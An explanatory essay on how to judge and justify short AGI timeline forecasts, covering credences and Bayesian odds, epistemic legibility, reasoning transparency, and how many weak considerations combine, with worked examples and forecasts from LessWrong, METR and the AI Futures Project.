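# Justifying a short AGI timeline when the reasoning is too complex to summarise

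## What it means to hold a short timeline without a short argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. People who follow the field closely disagree by decades about when it will arrive. A person's *timeline* is the probability they assign to each possible arrival date. A government or a research group would prepare differently for AGI in two years than for AGI in thirty. But some people with the shortest timelines cannot explain them briefly, or choose not to, so others have to judge these estimates without knowing the reasons for them.

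In *What are the strongest arguments for very short timelines* (December 2024), Kaj Sotala put that question to fellow users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, many of whom expected AGI within five years. When he looked for their arguments, he mostly found one of three replies. Some people said they had thought about it a lot and weren't going to explain. Some pointed out that staff at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to expect AGI that soon. Others said a short timeline felt intuitive given the progress so far.

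He compared these replies with surveys of researchers. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, the median time to a 50% chance of AGI was 23 or 92 years, depending on the question's wording. In a smaller poll of 138 researchers at a 2024 workshop, 16.6% chose "5 years or less" and 37% chose "20+ years".

The three replies concern the speaker's effort, other people's opinions, and how the conclusion feels, and none contains a claim about AI that a listener could check. Any of these might still be useful evidence, but Sotala wanted a discussion of what current models cannot do and exactly how people expect developers to overcome those limits. The nearest thing he had found was a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, and even that struck him as a list of further things one could try. A few respondents gave the kind of argument he wanted,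 including the forecaster Eli Lifland, who reasoned from benchmark trends, but others gave the kind of reply he was complaining about.

### Credences, medians and odds

A *credence* is how strongly a person believes a claim, expressed as a probability. It is easy to mistake one for a flat prediction. One of Sotala's respondents summarised his answer as superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arriving between January and August 2026, then gave that scenario a 20% chance. Those months have passed without it, but this doesn't refute him, because he also gave an 80% chance that the scenario wouldn't happen.

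A timeline contains a credence for every date. Its *median* is the date by which the person gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, and its 10th *percentile* is the date by which they give it a 10% chance. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave a 60% chance that an "automated coder" would exist by January 2030 and an 80% chance that one would exist by January 2035. (An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.) January 2030 is therefore the 60th percentile of his timeline for that milestone. His median is somewhat earlier, and he gives a 20% chance that the milestone arrives after January 2035 or never.

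"Short timeline" is a vague term unless it comes with a number of years and a probability. A person with 15% on the next five years and a person with 90% on the next two may both use it, but the first needs much less support for their position. In a reply to Sotala, one writer argued that nobody has a good model of what AGI requires, so forecasters know roughly where the field is and how fast it is moving but not how far it has to go. The writer concluded that forecasters should give a significant chance to AGI arriving in two to five years. That seems a fair argument for spreading probability over many years, with a substantial share on the early ones, but it doesn't support putting most of the probability on 2027.

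Credences ought to move when evidence comes in, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a 20% credence becomes odds of 1 to 4 (20% for, 80% against). For a claim H and a piece of evidence E:

P(H given E) / P(not-H given E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)

The left side is the odds after seeing the evidence. The first fraction on the right is the odds before seeing it, and the last is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

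Suppose Anna gives a 20% chance to AGI by the end of 2029. She then reads a report that she judges was three times as likely to appear if AGI is that close as if it isn't. Her odds go from 1 to 4 up to 3 to 4, which is a credence of 3/7, or about 43%. Boris reads the same report and agrees about the factor of three, but he started at 5%, or 1 to 19, so he ends at 3 to 19, or about 14%. Neither has made a mistake. Even if Anna explained the report perfectly and Boris accepted everything she said, his credence would still be far below hers because he started with a lower one.

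### How far forecasts differ

The latest big shift came in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts for the AI Futures Project in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which they define as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AGI, a stronger milestone they define as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks,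 will arrive before 2028.

These are large moves. Daniel Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish author, had put a 50% chance on the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Kokotajlo had already moved his median for the automated coder once that year, from late 2029 to mid 2028, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Others who expect AGI soon are less confident about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman researcher that year at under 50%, though "not so far under". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now gives 2028 or 2029 as his estimate for human-level AI, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 his estimate was five to ten years.

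In the large survey that Sotala cited, a broader group of researchers gave much later dates, though some time ago. Counted from 2023, the two medians fall in the mid-2040s and after 2110. Changing the wording of the question moved the median by almost seventy years, so it is hard to treat either date as precise. Even the earlier date is nearly two decades after 2027.

Some of this spread has causes other than disagreement. The researchers answered three years before METR's report came out, and many of them may have changed their minds since. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so a person who expects a pause could accept their reasoning and still give a later date. People also define AGI differently. One of Sotala's respondents held that it had existed since 2022, because ChatGPT was artificial, intelligent and general. Planned Obsolescence's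 *Not all short timelines are created equal* suggests that much of the dispute over AI risk may still be a dispute about timelines, even now that relative sceptics say AGI is five or ten years off.

Definitions and dates explain only part of the difference between these forecasts, and some of it is real disagreement. Mowshowitz uses the AI Futures Project's milestone and has read the same METR report, yet he gives 2027 a probability below 50%, while Lifland and colleagues call it likely. Both are much further from the 2023 survey than from each other, but it is harder to say how much of that gap is disagreement.

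Forecasters may also be looking at different evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends predict, and that the gap is growing. He uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released data of the same detail and quality. So the strongest recent case for 2027 rests on one company's records, a leading case against it rests on those of two others, and outsiders cannot compare the records directly.

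### Reporting, explaining, justifying, persuading

"Why do you think AGI is so close?" can mean several things, and people with short timelines often answer a different question from the one the asker meant.

*Reporting* a credence just means stating it. Lifland does this when he says his median used to be about 2030 and is now 2027. A report succeeds if it is honest and precise enough to use, and it needs no argument.

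*Explaining* a credence means saying how you came to hold it. Lifland and colleagues do this when they name METR's assessment as the biggest source of their change of mind. We judge an explanation by whether it is true, so "I picked it up from my colleagues" can be an excellent one.

*Justifying* a short timeline means showing that the evidence supports the number, whatever caused the belief. Someone may have adopted a short timeline because their friends had one and found good arguments afterwards. Those arguments justify the belief but don't explain why the person first held it. The reverse can also happen. Mowshowitz accepts that METR's report moved people, and thinks the direction was broadly right, but he says many of these updates look like people correcting an earlier failure to update. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. If he is right, "the METR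 report convinced me" correctly explains how some people arrived at 2027, but it is a rather poor account of the evidence for that date.

*Persuading* means changing the listener's credence. A vivid story can do this with very little justification, and even a sound justification can fail to do it, as Boris's case shows. Trying to persuade also distorts the other acts. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. He may well believe every date he gives, but a listener who wants to know his credence has to allow for the difference between it and the message he thinks the public needs.

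People who object that a short timeline comes without an argument are mostly questioning whether it is justified. Someone who declines to explain their view may still have support for it, and reporting a number doesn't commit them to persuading anyone. Whether they owe the listener more than the number depends partly on what they want the listener to do with it. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause or slow frontier development, and their credences alone would be weak grounds for asking that.

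### Why the explanation may be missing

Sometimes there are too many considerations to summarise, where a *consideration* is a fact or argument that raises or lowers a credence. A respondent in Sotala's thread who thought AGI "basically 100% likely before 2030" gave eleven informal points, from the behaviour of multimodal models to the concentration of talent and money. He mentioned about fifty references and said that making the case formal would be quite a lot of work. No single point on his list comes close to establishing near-certainty. If his estimate is right, it is because of how the points combine, which he did not explain.

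The judgement may also be intuitive. The holder has seen a good deal of AI progress and has a sense of where it is going, but can't reconstruct the steps behind it. Another respondent expected Sotala to classify his view as "feels intuitive", but objected that it wasn't pure intuition, because over the previous decade most predictions of AI progress had turned out too slow. A listener could check that reason, and it supports shifting one's dates earlier, but it doesn't establish by how much. Presumably he relied on intuition for that.

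A third possibility is that the listener lacks the background to judge the argument. One of the longer answers to Sotala came from someone who had spent a research career using neural networks to understand human cognition. He thought that experience was relevant, though he added that he was biased, like everyone else. His argument depends on how easily developers can give language models episodic memory, the memory for particular events. Anyone can follow the claim that the remaining gap is small, but judging it takes knowledge that most readers don't have and can't get from a forum post.

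The same person also wrote that he would say no more publicly about the memory step, because "convincing predictions are also blueprints for progress." He published the outline anyway because he had decided that capable teams would soon work it out themselves, and that it mattered more for safety researchers to take short timelines seriously. Another respondent, Helm-Burger, also said he was withholding the full details of his case for AGI around 2027.

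Withholding now happens on a much larger scale. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that saying exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR had kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what they are missing, which they don't when someone says only "I've thought about this a lot". Mother Jones's *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) still quoted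 a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who is herself alarmed, calling for far more concrete evidence.

The person may also have no good reason for their timeline. They may have absorbed it from the people around them, or assumed that their thinking made progress because they spent a long time on it. They could be sincere, and may be no better able than the listener to notice the problem. An honest person could say "I've thought about this a lot" in any of these situations.

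Further questions can help distinguish these cases. Someone with too many considerations to list can still give one when asked, say roughly how much it moves them, and then give another. Someone relying on intuition can't do that, but may have made similar judgements before that others could score. If the listener lacks the background to follow the argument, a third party with that background should be able to follow it and report back. If the obstacle is secrecy, someone with access can look, as METR did. A forecaster with no good reason may pass one of these tests by luck, but would struggle to keep passing them. Most of the people in Sotala's thread never faced any of these tests, so their silence alone is weak evidence either way.

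## Making reasoning open to checking

Some of the people who gave Sotala no argument may well have had one, but he couldn't tell because their replies contained nothing he could check. Two writers have explained in some detail how authors can avoid leaving readers in that position, and one of them directly addresses the case where an author can't give the reasons.

### Checkable and correct are different things

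Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a blogger who checks samples of the claims in nonfiction books, noticed that some books were much easier to check than others. In *Epistemic Legibility*, she says a work has high *epistemic legibility* if a reader can easily find the claims its conclusion depends on and see how to check them. A figure for English GDP in 1700 is very legible if it comes with the tax records it was based on and the method used to interpret them, even if the figure is wrong. "Historically, England was rich" is not legible, and "Historically, England was richer than France" is somewhere in between.

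Because legibility is separate from correctness, a work can have either without the other. Van Nostrand gives examples of all four combinations.

Her example of *true and legible* work is a post by the historian Bret Devereaux, who argues that Sparta was unusually unequal even for its time. He cites ancient authors on the yearly declaration of war that let Spartans kill helots, their enslaved population, without penalty, and compares this with Athenian law, which treated killing a slave as murder. A reader can dispute a source or his inference from the comparison without responding to the whole post.

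Her example of *true and illegible* is an essay by Ray Arnold, which claims that anyone who wants to coordinate thousands of people has "about five words" to do it. She thinks Arnold is obviously right that bigger audiences need simpler messages. But he gives no evidence or reasoning, and she says that if she thought he had exaggerated the effect, she wouldn't know where to start.

Carol Dweck's *Mindset*, which argues that people do better when they believe they can develop their abilities, is the example of a *false and legible* work. Van Nostrand thinks the book is very wrong and can say exactly where, because Dweck described her experiments in detail. In one, researchers praised some children for being smart and others for working hard, and Dweck gave the exact words. Such details let the blogger Scott Alexander object that changing three words was a tiny intervention to have produced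 such large effects, and let Van Nostrand object that the researchers had lied to the children about their scores. Readers who judge Dweck more kindly can still see what the dispute is about.

Her *false and illegible* case comes from early in the covid pandemic, when the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control maintained that the virus couldn't be airborne because its particles were larger than five microns. They never said where that threshold came from. A researcher spent dozens to hundreds of hours tracing it and found that it probably came from studies of tuberculosis, which has to get deeper into the lungs than most pathogens. If the agencies had cited a source from the start, people could have found the mistake much sooner.

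Illegible claims also make a lot of work for critics. Van Nostrand can argue about X when someone gives it as their reason for believing Y. If they just shrug when she asks why, she has to imagine every reason they might have, answer them all, and still allow for one she missed. A critic of an unexplained "50% by 2030" would have to deal with benchmark trends, investment, inside information and AI's effect on AI research, and the speaker could then say that none of these was the reason. Many critics will sensibly give up. Van Nostrand notes that this penalises legibility, since authors who give their reasons attract more criticism than those who don't.

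Precise numbers and careful citations don't by themselves make a conclusion legible. Van Nostrand describes advertisements for alternative medicine that give exact, well-sourced counts of neurons but never connect them to what the pill does. She also found a serious gap in *Against the Grain*, James C. Scott's generally well-sourced book about the earliest states, which doesn't define "state" in its first three chapters. A timeline can have both faults. Its author may document a rise in benchmark scores without saying how those scores lead to AGI, or may forecast AGI without saying what would count as AGI. A very wide estimate can still be legible, as in Van Nostrand's example of an effect somewhere between 0.1 and 10,000 times.

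She also accepts reasons that aren't scientific, such as "gut feeling" or "someone I really trust told me so", as long as the author labels them.

### Naming the kind of support

Luke Muehlhauser (2017) turned that sort of labelling into a method in *Reasoning Transparency*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He wanted readers of an analysis to be able to answer the question "How should I update my view in response to this?" He makes three main recommendations:

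- Open with a summary that links each main conclusion to the argument for it.
- Show which considerations matter most to those conclusions.
- Say how confident you are in each major claim, and what support you have for it.

He doesn't expect authors to document everything. His extreme case is a malaria charity review with 125 endnotes by the charity evaluator GiveWell, and he thinks most analysts shouldn't put in that much effort. Showing which considerations matter most takes less work, though he admits that his own report on carbohydrates and obesity didn't make clear that randomised trials had influenced him most. The respondent who gave Sotala eleven points and mentioned about fifty references had the same problem. Readers could look up the references, but they couldn't tell which points had brought him so close to certainty.

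Muehlhauser lists 18 kinds of support an author might have for a claim. The left column below condenses his list, and the right column adds what a listener could do with each kind.

| Support the author has | What a listener can do |
|---|---|
| Studies the author examined carefully or only skimmed, and felt well or poorly qualified to assess | Read the studies, starting with any the author skimmed |
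| Facts that the author can or can't easily source | Look them up, or ask where they came from |
| Expert opinion that the author can or can't easily assess | Ask which experts, and whether others agree |
| A simple or complex argument that seems strong or questionable to the author | Look for the weakest step |
| A source the author has forgotten but remembers trusting | Try to find it again |
| A vague impression from reading or conversations | Ask roughly what the author read, and whom they talked to |
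| A general intuition about how the world works | Ask how the author's similar intuitions have turned out |

Weak support for a claim is useful to readers who know it is weak. Muehlhauser guessed that developing a better measure of sleep would cost $2–20 million. He told readers that his cost figures came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by an order of magnitude, so anyone with a quote from a manufacturer would know to use that instead.

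In a report on consciousness, he estimated the probability that various animals are conscious and printed a table of four relevant factors for each species. He disclosed that he had first produced the probabilities by intuition, then thought about what seemed to be influencing him, and filled in the table last. He added that he had "limited introspective access" to why his brain had produced those numbers and not others. Without this disclosure, readers would naturally assume that he had calculated the probabilities from the factors. Disclosing the order of work would also help with timelines, where a forecaster may settle on a date first and build the spreadsheet afterwards.

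### Two admissions from Open Philanthropy

When authors can't give much of their reasoning, Muehlhauser writes, "it's most transparent to simply say so." He illustrates this with quotations from earlier Open Philanthropy texts.

One of them concerns an AI timeline. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) to support its plan to make AI risk a major priority. He put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. By this he meant AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wrote that his view rested on "a large number of undocumented conversations" and that he therefore couldn't realistically hope to be very convincing.

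He then said which parts of his case an outsider could check. Anyone could repeat his search for expert surveys and trend data, but the surveys and data hadn't influenced him much. Checking his account of recent progress in machine learning would take technical knowledge, or an adviser who had it. He gave much more weight to detailed discussions of the main unsolved problems in AI, chiefly with three friends in the field: Dario Amodei (who now runs Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were drafting a document on those problems but hadn't published it. Karnofsky thought that even with the details, most readers couldn't judge whether the advisers had picked the right problems or how soon anyone might solve them. He was relying on his impression that the three were strong researchers who thought sensibly about what would be hard for AI and accurately reported what others in the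 field believed. Outsiders who wanted to reach the same view, he wrote, would have to build their own trusted relationships with researchers or become experts themselves.

Karnofsky also said his estimate would have been lower if the advisers had identified more unsolved problems or more varied ones, or had given lower probabilities themselves. Much later dates in the expert surveys would also have lowered it, though by less.

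This is much more useful than "I've thought about it a lot". A reader learns whose judgement Karnofsky relied on and why he trusted them, and that they were his friends, early in their careers and not a representative sample. The main weakness is that the most important support was the hardest to check. The findings that would have changed his view most were private too, so if the advisers' list of problems had doubled the following year, his readers wouldn't have known.

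The other admission comes from Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015) and concerns the danger of people losing control of an advanced AI agent, rather than timelines. The report concludes that there is no clear way to build such an agent that avoids every problem of this sort. It explains in a footnote that the reasoning "cannot be easily summarized" and rests on reading and many informal conversations, and it refers readers to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The next footnote uses the same words about a claim that machine learning had made more progress on acquiring knowledge than on acquiring appropriate goals, and cites a similar argument by Steinhardt.

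Muehlhauser presents both admissions as good practice, but readers learn less from Open Philanthropy's footnotes than from Karnofsky. The footnotes include the kind of support and somewhere to read more, but not who was in the conversations, how much those conversations mattered compared with the book, or what would have changed the authors' minds.

### What it costs to explain

Open Philanthropy had practical reasons for leaving so much out. In *Challenges of Transparency* (2014), it reported that much of its public writing took weeks or months to go from draft to publication, because writing about a grant meant writing about another organisation, which then wanted to discuss the wording. It also said that facts and logic alone generally can't justify a giving decision. Even simple decisions involve guesswork, and it is hard to publish guesses and keep a reputation for reliability.

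Two years later, Karnofsky's *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016) described a growing gap between the reasons staff had for their views and the reasons they could share efficiently. Two blog posts about AI risk had taken him more than 70 hours, plus many other people's time, and still gave only a broad outline. Because the public saw only that outline, few public criticisms helped. He also warned that opponents of a policy could use a detailed explanation to anticipate a grantee's actions, or might harass staff, and that work on AI risk could make Open Philanthropy look anti-technology to some people and obsessed with technology to others. The organisation stopped writing in detail about every grant.

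Karnofsky had felt very differently in 2007, when he saw "mind-blowing arrogance" in large foundations that kept their reasoning confidential. By 2017, in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, he could hardly think of a case where a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new point and changed his mind. Useful criticism came mostly from a few well-informed people, who tended to have some relationship with the organisation already. He conceded that a smaller part of the explanation for his change of view was less flattering, namely that people value openness when they are outsiders who need information and lose interest once they are insiders. He kept writing in public, partly because it clarified his thinking and partly because he worried about how the next generation of informed critics would learn anything if every serious conversation was private.

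Several readers thought Karnofsky had misjudged the harms and benefits of publishing. Vipul Naik objected that he gave no example of publishing having harmed Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky replied that it had suffered little such harm but was trying to avoid risks. Others argued that private critics often start out as readers of public work, so their later contributions should count partly as a benefit of publishing. One reader said that Open Philanthropy's publications had saved him months of duplicated research. Karnofsky agreed that readers sometimes became valuable critics, but he thought this was a reason to publish enough to interest them, not the full case.

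His account comes from a single organisation, and the 70 hours is almost the only specific figure in it, but it is still good evidence that a full explanation can take more effort than it is worth. It gives forecasters much less reason to say nothing about the kind of support they have. A private forecaster has no grantees to consult and less of a reputation to protect, and could probably write a paragraph on the basis for their timeline in under an hour. Someone who worries about giving AI developers a blueprint can say that they are leaving something out for that reason.

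### Being entitled to believe, and to be believed

Some people would draw a harsher conclusion about the forecaster who can't explain a number, which is that they shouldn't believe it themselves. The argument goes like this:

1. You are entitled to believe something only if you have good support for it.
2. If you have good support for something, you can explain what that support is.
3. So if you can't explain your support for something, you aren't entitled to believe it.

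The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Premise 1 seems right as long as "support" covers everything that bears on whether the belief is true, including things the person couldn't put into words. If "support" covers only what the person can state, premise 1 already contains the conclusion.

The argument fails at premise 2, though how badly depends on what "explain" means. If it means explaining briefly, Karnofsky's 70 hours are a counterexample. If it means explaining to anyone who asks, a specialist would lose the right to a belief whenever a beginner asked about it. If it means explaining in public, nobody could be entitled to a belief that rests on confidential information, and Anthropic's staff would have to give up many of their beliefs about their own company. Even the most defensible version, that people with good support for a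 belief could explain that support to themselves in private with unlimited time, isn't always true. Suppose someone checked a report carefully in 2024 and now remembers only its conclusion and that it was sound. They still have decent support for the conclusion, which is why Muehlhauser includes forgotten sources on his list.

Premise 2 is partly true, since people with good support for a belief can usually produce at least part of it. So a forecaster who spends an afternoon trying to say why they believe in a 2030 timeline, and comes up with nothing, should probably become less confident, though they don't have to drop the belief.

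A strict rule would also tempt people to invent reasons. Van Nostrand used to look for articles that agreed with what she already believed and link to them as support. She regrets this because the articles weren't her reasons, and refuting them wouldn't necessarily have changed her mind. A forecaster who feels obliged to give a reason can cite a chart in the same way. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, also worries that demands for legibility can push people away from good judgement that they can't put into words.

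Someone can be entitled to a belief without being entitled to *be believed*, because the listener doesn't have the same evidence. A reader of Karnofsky's post hadn't taken part in his conversations, and had only his description of them and whatever they already knew about him. So it could be unreasonable for the reader to adopt his estimate even if it was reasonable for him to hold it. He seems to have accepted this when he said he didn't expect to be very convincing. But a reader who hadn't found a mistake in the estimate had no grounds for calling it wrong either.

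Van Nostrand considers illegibility a good reason not to engage with a claim, but a fault only when an author calls for action and the people who are supposed to act can't see what the call rests on. Someone who mentions over dinner that they put a 50% chance on AGI by 2030 isn't asking for anything. If they use the number to persuade a student to drop out of university, the student is entitled to know a good deal about where it came from. Karnofsky's case falls between these. He used his estimate mainly to decide what Open Philanthropy itself should work on, so he owed the public less explanation than if he had been asking a government to stop AI companies from training new models.

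### Rewriting a bare number

A forecaster could use the advice to revise "50% by 2030, but I can't explain why" as follows. The forecaster, Clara, and everything in her statement are invented.

> I give a 50% chance that by the end of 2030 AI will be able to do almost any computer-based job as well as a skilled professional. I formed that estimate as an overall impression and worked out the parts afterwards. The growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete matters most to me. I've read METR's work on this closely and feel able to judge it. Without that trend I'd say about 25%. Next come my conversations with four researchers at AI companies, who tell me AI has greatly sped up their own work. I can't repeat the details, and two of them own shares in their employers. Without those conversations I'd say about 40%. The rest comes from a feeling that when people name an obstacle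 to AGI, it tends to be overcome within a couple of years, though I haven't counted the cases. I've only skimmed the arguments that AI does worse in real workplaces than on tests, and I'm assuming that governments don't force a long pause. I'm also leaving out one technical idea because publishing it might help developers. It changes my estimate by five percentage points at most. I'd drop to about 30% if, at the end of 2027, AI still needed a person to rescue it on most software projects that take a week. I'd go up to about 65% if by then it was finishing most week-long projects alone, in other fields as well as in software.

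Clara still hasn't given a full argument, but critics no longer have to guess her reasons. Someone who thinks software tasks reveal little about other kinds of work can challenge her on that, knowing that if she agrees, her estimate could fall to about 25%. Someone who distrusts people with shares in AI companies can discount the conversations, which matter less to her. A sceptic can send her the workplace evidence she admits she has only skimmed. At the end of 2027, anyone can ask her whether she has changed her estimate.

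Nobody else can check the conversations, the technical idea or the feeling about obstacles. Her "without that" figures are also guesses about her own mind, and Muehlhauser's experience with his animal probabilities suggests that she may not know it very well. She has at least warned readers that the number came first.

Other forecasters would find the exercise less comfortable. Suppose Dan starts with the same bare number, tries to write a statement like Clara's, and ends up with "I got 50% from two colleagues I respect, and I haven't looked into their reasons." From this short, clear statement, listeners know to ask the colleagues about the reasoning and not to count Dan as a third person who looked at the evidence and arrived at 50%.

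## How many small considerations add up to a probability

Clara could name the three things that mattered most to her estimate. Other forecasters rely on a dozen or more considerations, none of which matters much alone. A short summary therefore leaves out most of their evidence and can look weak even if their estimate is sound.

### Ten weak considerations

Suppose Elena starts with a 10% credence that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then thinks of ten considerations, and judges each to be 1.3 times as likely to be true if AGI is that close as if it isn't. Any one of them would only take her from 10% to about 13%. But if the ten are independent, she can multiply the likelihood ratios:

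1/9 × 1.3¹⁰ ≈ 1/9 × 13.8 ≈ 1.53

Odds of 1.53 to 1 are a credence of about 60%.

Elena's friend Farid asks why she is so confident, and she gives him three of her ten considerations. Farid also started at 10%, and he accepts all three. Each multiplies his odds by 1.3, so together they multiply them by about 2.2, which takes him to about 20%. He decides that Elena is badly overconfident, since she claims 60% and has given him reasons for 20%. His arithmetic is right, but he has assumed that she told him everything. She could have added that she had seven more considerations of about the same strength, but he would have had to take her word for it.

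She could also list all ten, but this may backfire with an attentive listener. The Rotman School of Management describes research in which people heard either three or nine arguments. People who weren't very involved in the issue found nine more persuasive than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. More involved people thought harder about the arguments and found nine weak ones less persuasive than three. Farid might react the same way because he assumes that anyone with a strong argument would have used it. He could reasonably conclude that Elena doesn't have one, but if nobody on either side does, that is little evidence about when AGI will arrive.

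Karnofsky described a similar misunderstanding in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). He had seen intelligent people give a single, rather unconvincing reason when asked why they believed something. He suspected some of them were weighing many considerations, couldn't list them all with their weights, and offered one of the heavier ones. This was a guess about their thinking, and a person with only one bad reason would have given the same answer.

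Elena's 60% is also very sensitive to small misjudgements. The same ten considerations would give her about 41% if each had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and about 76% if each had 1.4. Hardly anyone could tell by reflection which of those ratios a consideration deserved. Random errors would partly cancel out, but if she tends to slightly overrate signs of progress, all ten errors will raise her estimate.

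### Counting the same evidence twice

The ten considerations have to be independent in the sense that, once you know whether AGI is coming by 2030, learning that one of them is true shouldn't change how likely you think the others are. If Elena really has five considerations and has counted each one twice under different descriptions, the combined factor is 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, and her credence should be about 29%.

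Overlap is usually partial. For two pieces of evidence, E1 and E2, the exact rule is:

likelihood ratio of both = likelihood ratio of E1 × likelihood ratio of E2 given E1

So Elena should judge each new consideration as if she already knew all the earlier ones. If E2 only restates E1, its likelihood ratio given E1 is 1 and it adds nothing. If each of her five repeats adds a little new information, and so has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 instead of 1.3, she ends up at about 40%.

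METR's assessment of Anthropic partly overlapped with what AI companies had already said about their own pace. The outside check added some evidence, but people who had already taken the companies' statements into account should have changed their probability estimates less than people hearing about the speed-up for the first time.

Overlap is hard to notice when nobody has written the considerations down. Elena might see a graph of AI task lengths in January, hear from a colleague in March that AI is managing longer projects, and listen in May to an interview with someone who changed his mind because of the graph. Each of these makes AGI feel a bit closer. By the summer she may remember three impressive pieces of news and forget that at least two of them came from the graph. (The same problem arises across people when ten forecasters have all read the same report.) With a written list, she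 could ask whether each item would still have surprised her after she had seen the others. She can't easily do this with an overall feeling, because she no longer knows what went into it.

Farid is in an even worse position. If Elena's evidence supports 29% instead of 60%, she may still give him the same three reasons.

### Eleven points from Sotala's thread

The respondent to *What are the strongest arguments for very short timelines* who thought AGI was nearly certain before 2030 did write his considerations down, so it is possible to look for overlap. This is one way of grouping his eleven points:

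| What he listed | What the points have in common |
|---|---|
| AI already generalises to some extent; its basic techniques generalise and scale; training on several kinds of data helps with unfamiliar tasks; general models often beat specialised ones; computing power can more or less brute-force intelligence | Larger and more general models keep getting better |
| AGI has gone from a taboo to an open goal of the major labs; spending and talent are highly concentrated on it | Investment in AGI |
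| Combining old techniques brings large gains; ordinary engineers get more out of existing models with simple additions | Easy improvements remain |
| Leading experts have greatly shortened their timelines | Experts' reactions, probably to the progress in the first row |
| AI-generated training data doesn't necessarily make models worse | One possible obstacle is smaller than people feared |

It is hard to find eleven independent considerations here, though someone else might divide them differently. He says that the spending reinforces his point about the labs' goals. The experts' change of mind may add some information, since they know things he doesn't, but he also says that recent progress surprised them. His references also overlap. Most of the twelve he names concern learning that carries over between tasks, robots or kinds of data, and adding more papers that support the same consideration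 mainly makes that consideration more certain.

The grouping greatly affects how strong each consideration must be. Suppose "basically 100%" means 99%, and he started at 10%. He then needs a combined likelihood ratio of 891. Eleven independent considerations would need to average about 1.9 each, while five would need to average about 3.9. If he started at 50%, the averages would be about 1.5 and 2.5.

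Even 2.5 seems high for most of these points, because the alternative to AGI before 2030 includes worlds where AGI arrives in 2035. In those worlds, we would also expect general models to have been beating specialised ones in 2024, and large companies to have been spending heavily on AGI. So his list is much better evidence that current methods can lead to AGI than that they will do so before 2030. A forecaster with a short timeline needs evidence about how fast progress will be, or about how much is left to do. His point about easy improvements comes closest to this, but it doesn't give a date.

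He also lists no considerations against AGI by 2030. If Elena had four, each as strong as one of her ten in favour, her credence would fall from 60% to about 35%.

### Many weak arguments or one strong one

Jonah Sinick, a mathematician by training who once worked at GiveWell, used to look for one relatively strong argument on each important question, such as whether philanthropists should focus on AI risk. His views kept changing as he learned more. He noticed that on questions without clear-cut evidence, new information seemed to support some people's existing views more often than it supported his. Yet these people sometimes gave arguments so weak that he couldn't see why they mentioned them. He came to think that they were relying on many independent weak arguments, and decided to do the same.

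Sinick's main example is the claim that studying a quantitative subject at university raises a person's expected earnings. He gives six arguments for it, including that graduates in these subjects earn more and that many well-paid jobs need quantitative skills. He then gives counterarguments to all six, such as the possibility that these graduates had more ability to begin with. If each argument independently has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all six fail is about 1.6%. Sinick is only about 90% confident in the claim, partly because some of his counterarguments overlap.

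The 1.6% figure means only that at least one argument very probably survives. A weak argument that survives still gives only weak support, and the claim could be false anyway. To reach 90%, Sinick also needs to know how strongly the surviving arguments support the claim, what its prior probability was, and what the arguments against it are.

Sinick's method has an advantage over relying on one argument. If Elena loses one of her ten considerations, she drops from about 60% to about 54%. Someone who reached 60% on a single argument falls back to 10% if it fails. A forecaster whose views have changed little after several such losses may therefore have good reasons for that stability, but may also just be stubborn.

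The weak point is the assumption that the considerations are independent, which Sinick illustrates with an investor considering a startup. The sector is growing, the investor's colleagues like it, impressive people are moving into it, and the company's plans look good. A bubble could explain all four, because it attracts money and people, fools the colleagues, and spreads the ideas that make the plans look good. A forecaster who cites AI spending, the movement of talent, colleagues' opinions and their own sense of progress could be in the same situation.

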